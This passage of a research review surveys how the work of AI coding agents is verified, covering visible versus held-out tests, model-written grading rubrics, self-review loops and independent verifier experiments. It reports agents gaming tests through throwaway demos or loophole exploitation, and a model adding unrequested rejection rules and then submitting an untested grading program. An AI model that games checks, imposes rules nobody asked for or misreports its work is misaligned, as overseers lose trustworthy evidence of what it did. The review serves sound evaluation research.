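Two other sources also suggest that outright cheating is uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes testing 14 combinations of model and harness on small projects containing a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and reported success, and two did so twice. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports no evidence of reward hacking in two agent-written compilers. Those compilers rely on formal verification and checked computations as well as tests, which makes it harder to pass with a stored table of answers.

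To find out whether better visible tests would close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, and then tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The results were mixed. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other programs it barely moved. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work and lacked a reason to, but not one that finds the combinations too hard. (A gap can also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better program.)

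Held-out tests can also miss faults. Carlini's team of agents developed Anthropic's C compiler against a respected suite of more than 900 valid C programs, and the compiler passes the whole suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the extra failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. SpecBench exposed this weakness because it includes 61 tests of invalid programs. If the held-out suite had contained only valid programs, the compiler would have scored over 97%.

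The throwaway demos are harder for hidden tests to catch because they behaved like the original. They would probably have passed held-out browser tests too, leaving an evaluation gap close to zero. Ma and colleagues found the fault by reading the code. There is some evidence that reading is also the better way to detect cheating. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of short programming problems, a language model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and held-out tests added little.

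### A verdict without the test

Hidden tests can grade a program, but they help the agent improve it only if the agent sees the results. Although Ma and colleagues never showed the agents any test code, the agents could still tailor their programs to the tests from the test names and results alone. The Claude agents with access ran the tests between 35 and 114 times each.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what agents can do with much less feedback. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each for one software project. Every request started a new session on the code from the previous session, and the agent never learned whether its earlier work had passed. On average, 51% of the chains ended with a program that passed every hidden test.

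The researchers then told the agent whenever a request failed verification, without saying why, and allowed it one attempt at a repair. The share of completed chains rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. This message gives an agent almost nothing to game, but it also gives little help in finding the fault, and agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their failures. When the message named the failing test, they repaired a quarter to a half. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 points.

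## Models that write the rules for grading work

A judge, often a language model, grades work such as a security report or a hotel search against a rubric, a written list of criteria, because nobody can test such work by running it. When a model also writes the rubric, the criteria can be too easy, like the tests that let eleven dead options through in the new version of `less`, or so demanding that almost no good work passes.

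### Writing the rubric after seeing the work

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes how Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for agents that use websites to search, shop and fill in forms. The verifier reads the record of a run, including its screenshots, and decides whether the agent did what the user wanted. In early versions, a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call. Because the model had the record of the run while writing the rubric, it wrote lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy, or criteria that matched the agent's behavior instead of the task.

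Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel with a rating of at least 8, and the agent picks a well-rated hotel without comparing prices. If a model writes the grading rubric after seeing that run, the rubric may check only the rating and omit the price. To prevent this, Rosset and colleagues use one model call to write the rubric from the task alone and a later call to score the run.

This removes the influence of the run, but it doesn't tell the model what the user cares about. The rubrics also had the opposite fault, which the researchers call phantom criteria: requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its artists on Spotify. The old rubric also asked for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The verifier computes

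score = points earned ÷ points available

so every phantom criterion that an agent fails to guess increases the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator. The agent earned 5 points out of 9, which counted as a failure. With the three extra criteria gone, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

The fix was an instruction to tie each criterion to what the task requires and never to grade information the user didn't request. In another example, the score for a hotel search in Jakarta rose from 2 out of 8 to 9 out of 9. Phantom criteria explain only part of that change. Deleting the two phantom criteria from the old rubric would have left a score of 2 out of 4, still a failure, so the new version must also have graded the rest of the run differently.

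Rosset and colleagues also kept the rubric from penalizing one mistake twice. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. It loses points for the wrong name but not for the lookup. The task still counts as failed under a separate verdict on the outcome, because the user got the wrong answer.

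The researchers didn't measure the effect of each of these fixes separately. They attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement to better rubrics, but call this evidence anecdotal. They compared the finished verifier with two older ones, all running GPT-5.2. People had labelled 140 runs used during development and 106 others.

| Verifier | Failed runs it passed (140 / 106) | Successful runs it failed (140 / 106) |
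|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Rosset and colleagues' | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The new verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it still fails nearly a third of the successful ones. Some of those rejections may be right. The annotators judged the 106 runs before and after reading the verifier's reasoning. The verifier had failed 62% of the runs they first called successful, and about a third of those they still called successful at the end. Of the 34 individual outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator had credited an agent with finding a list of map names, then noticed that it never gave the list to the user. People do miss such errors, but they may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the study can't show how much each contributed to the changes.

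### Is the rubric strict, or the judge?

When grading looks too harsh or too soft, people tend to change the judge by using a stronger model or a stricter prompt. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge is the right thing to change. They invented 12 company cloud accounts, each with two security weaknesses, and wrote reports on them like those a security agent would produce. Some reports were correct, and others had one deliberate flaw, such as a missed or invented weakness. The judge model answered yes or no to each question in the rubric, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

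A researcher wrote one rubric with six questions per account, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another with twelve, based on the account's inventory. With either rubric, the judge caught every flawed report. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the researcher's questions but 4.2% with Opus's. Swapping the judge among three Claude models, merging the questions into one paragraph, or scoring each question from 1 to 5 changed these figures by only a few points.

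One account had a folder of payroll files open to the public, and the system kept no log of who had read them. A correct report named both problems. Opus's questions also called for a recommendation to close the folder, a note about missing locks on the storage accounts, and a remedy for every finding. A security consultant might well include all of these, but the task didn't require them.

Extra questions are costly when a report has to pass every one. If wrong rejections are independent,

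share of correct reports that pass ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p is the share of correct reports that pass each question. Ten questions that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports will together pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, although none of them looks bad by itself. Allowing a report one "no" raised another rubric by Opus from 5.6% of correct reports to 69.4%.

Without a rubric, the judges were too lenient instead. When asked only whether a report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that missed a weakness. Anthropic's early evaluator was also lenient, but it excused problems it had already found, whereas these judges had no instruction to look for omissions.

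Asgari and colleagues conclude that one should examine the rubric first and the judge last, but results from Rosset and colleagues limit this advice. When Rosset and colleagues kept a set of rubrics fixed and changed only the model that scored the runs, GPT-4o passed 34% of the failed runs and GPT-5.2 passed none. The three Claude judges belong to one recent generation and only had to compare a short report with a short inventory. A judge of browser runs has to find the evidence among dozens of screenshots, and an older model may overlook it however good the rubric is.

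A rubric that rejects nearly everything can also look excellent on paper. Its accuracy depends on how many of the test reports are flawed:

accuracy = share flawed × flawed reports caught + share correct × correct reports passed

Opus's rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. It is therefore 89% accurate on a set where 90% of reports are flawed, but only 52% accurate on an evenly divided set. Testing a check only on seeded faults also fails to show whether it rejects correct work, because a check that rejects everything has perfect strength. Anyone who measures strength also needs to measure how much correct work the check passes.

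### Agreeing with itself on 71 of 72

Asgari and colleagues next had the model try to repair the rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports. The model reread its questions for gaps and ambiguity in three rounds of self-review, but the pass rate stayed at 5.6%.

The researchers also had the model test and revise the rubric in a loop. The model wrote test reports and stated which ones should pass, a judge graded them with the rubric, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge disagreed. The model and the judge agreed on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports that the researchers had written.

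The loop couldn't find the fault because the model wrote its good examples to its own standard. Under that standard a good report recommends remedies, so every report meant to pass contained them, and the rubric passed those reports. Sion and April describe the same kind of shared misreading in programs and their tests, but here the misreading is about what counts as good work.

A few labels improved the rubric in a way the loop couldn't. The researchers gave Opus 36 reports on four of the accounts, each marked "pass" or "fail" without reasons. Opus also saw how the judge had answered each question, with disagreements flagged. After one revision, the rubric passed 80.6% to 83.3% of correct reports and still caught every flaw it had caught before. On the eight accounts for which Opus had seen no labels, the rubric passed 75% of correct reports.

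A report labeled "pass" that recommends nothing contradicts the belief that recommendations are required. Rereading the rubric wouldn't reveal this, because the information isn't in the rubric or the request. The labels also led Opus to add an open question about whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. That question caught reports that omitted a weakness no other question named.

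Then Asgari and colleagues let models review the improved rubric for four more rounds without labels. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every account, calling it "vague" in one note. The share of such omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept the question but turned it into a list of the items it expected. Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes wrote the answer into the question by stating that the inventory contained no further weaknesses. When Opus reviewed the hand-written rubric, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

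To see which questions did the damage, the researchers divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the questions that had failed it:

share for each question = 1 ÷ number of questions that failed the report

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed. A share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. On the account with the payroll files, three questions in Opus's revised rubric each failed all three correct reports, so each question took a third of the blame for each report, for a total of one point per question. Across all the revisions, models deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had each been the only one to catch a particular flawed report, and only 2 carried any blame. When models reviewed their own rubrics, they tended to delete useful questions and keep those that failed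 correct reports.

The researchers invented the accounts and the labels, but they found the same pattern with human labels in a dataset where annotators had marked whether answers stayed faithful to their source documents. Learning from 48 labelled answers raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46.4%. All the models that wrote, revised and applied the rubrics were Claude models, so the tendency to favor recommendations may be specific to them. Models from another company could drift toward something else.

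### A verifier for a Django bug

A check can also be a program that accepts or rejects a finished solution. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote such programs for 222 tasks, using only the information that an agent doing the task would have. The researchers then ran each program on a hidden set of solutions. The solutions, 4,993 in all, included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

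Every model's programs were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. They accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. Yin and colleagues combine the two:

score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A program that rejects everything scores zero. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in this comparison, 62.1. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. For the nine models whose detailed records the researchers analyzed, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. But eight models accepted valid solutions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones when the program only had to check which functions an agent had called.

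One of Astra's programs shows how a false oracle can pass its own author's tests. The task involved a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites.

1. Django has a feature called `OuterRef`, which lets one database query refer to another, and the bug made it refer to the wrong model. Astra had to write a program that would judge any proposed fix.
2. Astra included a rule that nobody had asked for: reject any fix that changes a file named `__init__.py`.
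3. To test its program, Astra wrote a fix of its own that should pass. This fix changed a different file, `query.py`.
4. The test failed at first for technical reasons, such as the format of the fix. Astra repaired these until its program passed the good fix and failed a bad one.
5. The benchmark's correct fix changes `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, which contains ordinary source code. Astra's program rejected that fix and three superficial variants of it without running any of them.

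The debugging in step 4 made the test run properly, but it couldn't expose the problem with the rule in step 2, because Astra's example of a good fix already obeyed that rule. Astra needed to test a valid fix that broke the rule. Ten more examples that edited `query.py` would also have passed. Bad fixes wouldn't have helped either, because a rejection for touching a forbidden file looks the same as a rejection for the right reason.

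The rule wasn't needed to reject the invalid fixes. Astra wrote programs for the same task in three other configurations, and all three accepted the four valid fixes and rejected all ten invalid ones.

In a banking task, Astra listed the tools that an agent was allowed to use but left out one that looks up a customer's past disputes. The lookup was permitted and changed nothing in the account. All nine valid solutions used it, so Astra's grading program rejected them. Here Astra's own good example never passed, because Astra had used up its allowed test runs. Astra acknowledged this in its final message and submitted the program anyway.

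Yin and colleagues traced 16 such programs to rules that the task didn't justify. For eight, the agent had tested only solutions that its rule allowed, and for the other eight, it had never seen a complete valid solution pass. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

Raising Astra's reasoning effort made little difference to its score, which changed by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. In the first harness, Astra also used up its allowance of test runs on 77 of the 127 tasks where the limit applied, up from 4 at lower effort.

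Existing benchmarks had faulty checks too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and threw out 45 because their original checks or answer keys were defective. In 35 of those 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Attacking a rubric to find what it omits

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses rubrics that bad answers can pass. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one passes.

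Repairing an omission can create a phantom criterion. If an answer puts Paris in the wrong place, a criterion that it "makes no false claim about where Paris is" catches the error. Requiring that the answer "states that Paris is in Europe" would also catch it, but would fail the good answer "Paris" too.

Their method has a model search for loopholes in the rubric before anyone uses it. This attacker writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion and still fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the described flaw is real and serious. If so, a repair agent revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops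 early after three rounds without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A rubric is correct on a pair if the better answer gets more marks, and a tie counts as half correct.

| How the model produced the rubric | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrote it directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Also described possible flaws in it and revised | 71.7% |
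| Also wrote answers that satisfied it, without trying to make them bad, and revised | 72.8% |
| Ran the full attack and repair loop | 77.1% |

The same model did every task except verification, and no person labelled anything. So a model can improve its own rubric, but asking it to imagine flaws helped little, and on one of the nine test sets it lowered the result from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairing imagined flaws can penalize valid answers. A bad answer that actually received full marks is much stronger evidence of a flaw. Longer rubrics didn't cause the gain either, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

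*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tested models on written instructions or rubrics that contained a loophole, which the models at first exploited in 50% to 70% of cases. Each model then criticized its own response, rewrote the rubric to close the loophole, and answered again under the new version. This reduced exploitation by more than 90% in creative writing and coding tasks, without further training.

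### Why self-review worked in some studies and failed in others

These results look contradictory, but the studies started with different faults and measured different things.

| Study | Fault in the rules | What guided the revision | What the measurement could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specification Self-Correction* | A loophole | The model's critique of its own response | Whether the model still exploited the loophole |
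| Yang and colleagues | Missing or loose criteria | Bad answers that got full marks | Which of two answers scored higher |
| Asgari and colleagues | Unrequested requirements | The model's own review and tests, then labels | Bad work passed and good work failed |
| Yin and colleagues | Unjustified rules | The model's own tests | Bad work passed and good work failed |

A loophole usually conflicts with the evident purpose of the task, so a model can recognize it from general knowledge, just as it can recognize a false claim about Paris. But whether a security report must recommend remedies depends on what the particular reader wants, and a model that guesses wrong has no information that would reveal the mistake.

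Ranking pairs of answers also hides when a rubric is too strict. If a rubric asks for a remedy and neither of two security reports recommends one, both lose the same mark and the better report still ranks higher. If a report had to satisfy every question to pass, both would fail. Yang and colleagues' gain of seven points is therefore compatible with rubrics that would reject most good work if somebody used them as a pass/fail test.

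Their attack searches only for bad answers that pass. A model could also write good answers to see whether any fail, but it may repeat the mistake of the 72 test reports or of the Django fix in `query.py`. It could instead deliberately break each of its own rules and check whether the request forbids the result, which would probably have exposed the ban on `__init__.py`. Yin and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but haven't tried them. This might not be enough for the security reports, since the model would have to judge a report without recommendations acceptable.

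Models can improve grading rules when human labels are used to choose which revisions to keep. Rosset and colleagues let a Claude agent edit their verifier's prompts and compare each version's verdicts with people's, undoing any change that made the verifier pass more failed runs. The agent improved on the human expert's best prompts when it started from them. When it started from blank prompts, the verifier's agreement with people (κ) reached about 0.55, compared with 0.7 for the expert's version. The agent mostly patched individual cases, while the expert drew general rules from them, such as separating nitpicks from critical failures.

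Asgari and colleagues built a similar control for rubrics. It blocks any new question that fails a report labelled correct, and it blocks the deletion of any question that is the only one to catch a flawed report. It also freezes every question that came from a person or from labels. With these rules, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet reworded the open question about other weaknesses so heavily that the software classified it as new and accepted it. The share of correct reports that passed then fell from 75% to 58%.

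## A separate verifier tested on three small services

A model that reviews its own rubric tends to keep the misunderstanding it started with. Human programmers have a similar problem with their own code, so engineers of safety-critical software have long had somebody else test it. In October 2026, Sion and April adapted that practice to coding agents and tested part of it.

### Independent verification before agents

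Standard 1012 from the engineering association IEEE (2005) covers this work and defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in writing the software and form their own understanding of the problem, because people close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it. Managerial independence means a separate organization chooses what to test, how and when. Financial independence means the developers don't control the verifiers' budget, so they can't use it to cut short an awkward investigation.

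The practice is still in use. IEEE (2025) published the latest edition of the standard in August 2025, and NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule in its software handbook, requires independent verification for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion. But separation can slow a project down. The U.S. Air Force found that the further a verification team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them, according to National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of Space Shuttle software.

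### Separate programs that fail together

Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The usual argument for the method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

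Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of them. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs.

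About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and its two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

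Coding agents give a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents from several companies had written in three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Voting among three programs still reduced failures, to an average of 131 inputs from 387 for a single program.

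Using different models helps only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when they all came from the same model.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to verification. A verification company could meet all three of IEEE's conditions and still license the same model as the builder, or one trained on much of the same public code. The chance that an error gets past both is

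escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the verifier tends to miss errors where the builder tends to make them. Suppose half of a job is easy, and neither agent makes mistakes there. On the hard half, the builder makes an error in 20% of cases and the verifier misses 60% of errors. The averages over the whole job are 10% and 30%, and multiplying them gives an escape rate of 3%. The true rate is half of 20% × 60%, or 6%. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the true rate to the product of the averages, here 2, for each pair of builder and verifier instead of inferring independence from who employs them.

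### Four gaps and a contract

According to Sion and April, a program running in production should do what people originally wanted if it satisfies the specification and the assumptions about its environment are true. They identify four places where this can fail. The table illustrates each with a service that takes payments and must never charge a customer twice.

| Gap | What differs | Example | Proposed treatment |
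|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | The specification doesn't mention retried payments | A person approves what the verifier must show |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The specification forbids a second charge, but the program makes one | Independent tests |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | No visible test retries a payment | Keep the verifier's tests from the builder |
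| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | Two servers handle the same retry at once | Revise the assumptions after incidents |

Testing a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. If the specification doesn't say how to handle retried payments, even a perfect verifier could approve a program that charges people twice.

The evaluation gap is the only one of the four with a formula, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. If an agent writes 20 programs, of which 19 pass all the visible tests and 13 pass all the held-out ones, the gap is 95% − 65%, or 30 points. The formula works only if the held-out tests are fair. In a pilot on 20 short functions, Sion and April found a gap of 0 on one set of problems and 10 points on the other. The 10-point gap came from a single program, which failed because the held-out tests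 required a particular result for a negative number, although the specification didn't define one.

For the requirement gap they propose a Verification Contract, which sets out what the verifier must demonstrate before release. It breaks each requirement into guarantees, which are claims that a test could disprove, and lists the evidence that each one needs. In their example, the requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. The guarantees are:

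- the service returns no document to someone who hasn't logged in;
- no request by one user returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search or an export;
- the service rejects an expired login;
- the service never returns a deleted document.

The evidence the contract requires includes tests of long sequences of requests and tests with random document numbers. The contract also sets a standard for the strength of the verifier's tests, which must reject every faulty version of the access checks. It lists whether an administrator may read every document as an open question, so that no agent decides it without saying so.

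An agent can draft the contract, but a person must approve it before any code exists, so a builder can't adjust the guarantees to suit its own program. In Anthropic's sprint contracts, by contrast, the builder drafted the criteria and another agent approved them. The contract grows with the number of requirements, and Sion and April hope people can review it even when there is too much code to read.

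### Counterexamples without the tests

The verifier works in two phases. In the first, it sees the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code behind them. It writes tests and can't change them later. In the second phase, it can read the code and add tests for weak points it finds.

When a test fails, the verifier sends the builder a counterexample containing the requests that caused the failure, what the program did, and the guarantee it violated. The builder doesn't receive the test itself, because it could then write code just to pass the verifier's tests, as some agents did when they satisfied browser tests with a throwaway demo. The builder could still write a special case for the input in the counterexample, so the verifier reruns all its tests on each new version. This exposes the special case if another test exercises the same behavior.

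The verifier doesn't suggest repairs either, because it would then be judging its own work. The coder and tester on the finite element tasks had a similar arrangement.

Sion and April also adapt the other two kinds of independence. The builder's own loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's goal must not depend on the builder's success. A final report lists, for each requirement, what the verifier confirmed, what it found violated and what it couldn't check. A person then decides whether to release the program.

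### The experiment

The experiment tested only technical independence. The verifiers worked directly from the specification, and nobody wrote or approved a contract.

Sion and April used three small services, each a single Python class with ten requirements. They wrote the first, which stores documents and takes payments. To avoid relying only on faults they had written themselves, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus an equipment-loan service. Each service came with a correct reference program, a few visible tests of ordinary cases, a larger set of held-out tests, and seeded faults. Each of the 46 faults was one small edit that left the reference program passing the visible tests but failing the held-out ones.

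Each service had five runs. In each run the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to revise them. The researchers then compared five sets of tests, all starting from that same program:

- the builder's own tests;
- tests by a verifier that saw only the specification;
- tests by a verifier that also saw the code;
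- tests by a verifier that went through both phases;
- tests by a verifier that went through both phases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

All the other verifiers used the builder's model in a fresh context. Verifiers that saw the code also received up to six mutants (altered versions of the program) that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. The builder had three rounds to respond to counterexamples and could reject any that contradicted the specification.

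Sion and April measured the strength of each set of tests by running it on the 46 faulty programs. They ignored any test that also failed on the reference program, so a verifier couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average faults caught | Genuine false oracles | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
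| Verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Verifier, with the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Verifier, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

(False oracles are shown as a share of the tests in each set. The token figures exclude the original building work.)

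The two-phase verifier caught 95.4% of the faults, compared with 85.1% for the builder's tests. Sion and April had registered this comparison before the runs. It treats each fault as one contest, which goes to whichever set of tests caught it in more of the five runs. The verifier won 11 contests, the builder won 1, and 34 were ties. If each side had an equal chance of winning the 12 contests that weren't ties, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

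2 × (1 + 12) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The figure stays at 0.006 after a correction for testing two hypotheses.

Those 12 faults came from only two services. The verifier did better on seven faults in the booking service and four in the documents service, and the builder did better on one in the documents service. On the loans service, the builder and every verifier that used the builder's model caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. These services were too easy to reveal a larger effect, which might appear on tasks where the builder's own tests are weaker.

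### Correct code that its author never tested

In all 15 runs, the builder's program passed every visible and held-out test, so the verifiers had no real bugs to find. The experiment shows that the verifier's tests provide stronger evidence about software that was already right, but it can't show that independent verification produces better software. It also can't determine Ghanem's ratio, which requires errors by the builder.

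Studies of much larger programs, such as SpecBench, have found large evaluation gaps. Here the builder was a strong model writing a single class from a precise specification, which may explain why it neither tailored its code to the visible tests nor misread what it had to build.

A fault in the documents service illustrates the weakness that remained. An app attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each payment. If the connection drops and the app resends the request with the same key, the service recognizes the key and doesn't charge the customer again. The specification ties the key to the user rather than to one login session, so the protection must still work if the customer logs in again before retrying.

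The builder implemented this correctly every time, but it never wrote a test in which someone retries a payment from a new session. The seeded fault ties the key to the session instead. A customer who logged in again could then pay twice, and all the builder's tests would still pass. A similar fault affected the marker that records how far a user has paged through a list. Out of ten chances to catch one of these two faults over five runs, the builder's tests caught none and the two-phase verifier's tests caught six.

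The missing test matters when somebody changes the program. The agents that built Anthropic's compiler, for instance, often broke old features while adding new ones. The builder's tests rejected about 95% of the small mechanical edits that Sion and April made to the reference programs, but that score didn't reveal the weakness. Interactions between features, such as a retry after a new login, are harder to catch than those edits.

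### Was it the fresh context?

In the main comparison, the two-phase verifier had more than a fresh context. Unlike the builder, it also spent about 126,000 extra tokens and saw mutants that its tests had missed. The builder might have come up with the second session if it had seen a few surviving mutants and been asked for more tests.

The verifier given only the specification, without the code or any mutants, is a cleaner comparison. It still caught 90.6% of the faults. But it also had extra tokens, and Sion and April didn't register this comparison in advance. To isolate the effect of the fresh context, they would need to give the builder the same number of extra tokens to improve its tests in its original session.

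Sion and April conclude that the phase before the verifier sees the code contributes most to catching faults. In the two-phase runs, the first phase alone caught a fault in 27 cases, the second phase alone in 7, and both in 186. But the second phase began with the first phase's tests already in place, so the verifier had less reason to test the same behavior again. The verifier that worked only with the code in view caught slightly more faults than the one that saw only the specification. I think these results support using both phases but give little indication of which one matters more.

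Showing the code to the verifier was also unusually safe, because the code was always right. Konstantinou and colleagues found that wrong code can mislead a tester. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that models shown buggy code wrote more tests that accepted the bug and fewer that exposed it. Tests that accept a bug are hard to spot afterwards. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that they pass on the faulty code and cover it, so a project that judges tests by passing and coverage will count them as good. Requiring the verifier to finalize its first tests before reading the code protects against this, but the experiment never tested that protection.

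The first phase had a clearer advantage in finding ambiguities. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents service. One was whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The verifier that saw only the specification raised this in three of five runs, and the two-phase verifier raised it in all five. The builder never raised it. Neither did the verifier that always had the code in view, perhaps because the code already contained an answer. None of them raised the question of what an administrator may read.

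### A verifier from another provider

GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, the same average as the builder's own tests, although it might be expected to catch more because its blind spots should differ. Compared with the two-phase verifier that used the builder's model, it did worse on 13 faults, better on none and the same on 33 (corrected p = 0.0005).

This result comes from one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at writing tests, and a stronger model from another provider might have done better. In the finite element experiments, even models that wrote good programs varied widely in how well they wrote tests.

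In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, to test whether a different model would catch errors that the original missed. A review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better overall than a review by the original model in a fresh session, but the two models found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another provider did no better than the original. Song couldn't check the records of the original model's reviews against its raw output, so these figures are less reliable than those from the three services.

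Song's result suggests keeping the first model's review and adding a second model's. That would probably have helped little on the three services, where GPT-5.5 caught no fault more reliably than the builder's model did.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verification used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per run. More troublingly, verifiers rejected correct programs. Sion and April simulated a simple release rule that blocks a program if any test fails. Under this rule, the two-phase verifier's tests blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, while the builder's own tests blocked no programs.

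Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' harness. Programmers often write one test that runs several times with different inputs, but the harness ran such tests without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference. The harness recorded each crash as a failed test. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that first appeared to be invalid.

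When Sion and April reran the same tests properly, the two-phase verifier blocked 8 of the 15 programs, the single-phase verifiers blocked 6 each, and GPT-5.5 blocked none. The main comparison became slightly stronger, with 11 faults for the verifier and none for the builder. The researchers hadn't planned this second analysis, but it required no new work from the models.

Genuine false oracles made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, but a few are enough when one failure blocks a release. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of 100 tests contains at least one wrong test with probability

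1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Checking the tests against a correct program removes most false oracles, but real projects rarely have a correct program to check against. In the experiment, tests that passed this check still blocked two correct programs by requiring the service to accept passwords made of characters it couldn't encode. The specification left open whether to accept such passwords, and the tests passed the check only because the reference program happened to accept them.

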